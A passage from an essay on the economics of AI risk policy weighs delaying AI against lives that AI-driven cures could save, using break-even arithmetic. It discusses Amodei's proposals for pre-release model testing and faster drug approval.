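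Posner's book set aside superintelligent machines because they seemed to be decades away. By his own rule, the $50,000 figure would not apply to them now, since most estimates of the risk from AI are far above one in a million. Using it would also distort the comparison with patients, because one patient valued at $7 million would count as much as 140 people killed by AI and valued at $50,000 each. For a delay that causes a tenth as many deaths as occur in a year, the break-even would rise from 0.077 percentage points to nearly 11.

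If the analyst uses the same dollar value per life for both groups, it cancels out and only the numbers of deaths matter. The value matters again if people can reduce the danger by spending money instead of waiting. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a value of about $10 million per life in the United States. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is justified to spend at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight.

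Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Spending on safety research could in principle make AI safer without delaying cures, but only if there is enough useful research to fund.

### Every input is a guess about people nobody can see

Other models that weigh the risks and benefits of AI together reach different conclusions. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Leigh's lecture at the University of Tasmania, posted online by the Australian Treasury, describes a model by the economists Growiec and Prettner in which, under some assumptions, people would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

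The disagreement comes largely from what each model assumes about people who cannot be identified. Estimating *s* requires imagining patients whom an undiscovered drug would have saved, and estimating *r* requires imagining people whom an AI would have killed if a laboratory had launched it a year earlier. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years applies to people who have received treatments that do not exist, and half of the 12 billion people Posner counts had not been born.

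Counting everyone equally therefore doesn't settle the original dispute, because neglect of either group can affect the estimates. A regulator who rarely thinks about untreated patients may assume that AI would save few of them. An investor who finds extinction hard to take seriously may estimate the risk as close to zero. Each could do this while still counting every death equally and doing the arithmetic correctly.

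An analyst can partly guard against this by giving a range for each input and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose the plausible values of *s*, the share of deaths AI would prevent, run from 1% to 50%. A one-year delay is worthwhile throughout that range if it cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and not worthwhile anywhere in the range if it cuts the risk by 0.001 points. But if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points, the delay is worthwhile only if *s* is below about 13%, and the calculation can't establish whether it is.

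### Measures that could help both groups

Since the inputs are so uncertain, a policy is easier to defend if it doesn't help one group by harming the other. Wiener calls measures that reduce several risks together "risk-superior moves". In June 2026 Amodei published two proposals that might qualify.

The first is stricter regulation of AI itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He wants the government's power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism.

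The second is faster approval of AI-assisted inventions. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and Amodei expects so many AI-designed drugs that they overwhelm it. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated comparison groups in place of some trial participants. They could drop the slower steps as soon as the replacements proved reliable.

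Amodei wants more caution with AI and less with drug approval because he thinks the regulators face different problems. AI may quickly produce dangers that nobody has dealt with before. Drug regulators have long experience, but they built their procedures for a slower flow of drugs that often fail.

In the break-even calculation, the tests are meant to increase *r*, while faster approval brings forward the benefits that *s* measures. If tests delayed an AI system by three months and the reforms took a year off the approval of the drugs it helped design, patients would get those drugs nine months earlier than under today's rules.

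But governments could speed up drug approval without delaying AI, so the three-month delay would still do harm. The reforms could also let through more harmful drugs, whose victims would be easier to identify than any others in this dispute. The tests would reduce the risk of extinction only if a dangerous system failed them.

Amodei runs a company that would have to pass the tests, and opponents dispute how serious the tests' drawbacks would be. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, compared the plan to the DMV, the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Sacks predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which would not adopt the same limits. In the same dispute, Amodei conceded that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their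 big promises to benefit the world. That is a reason to be careful about assuming a high value for *s*, though it doesn't show that the benefits will never come.

Medical progress that does not depend on superintelligence could also help both groups by making waiting less deadly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, and researchers would have 40 more years to make it safer.
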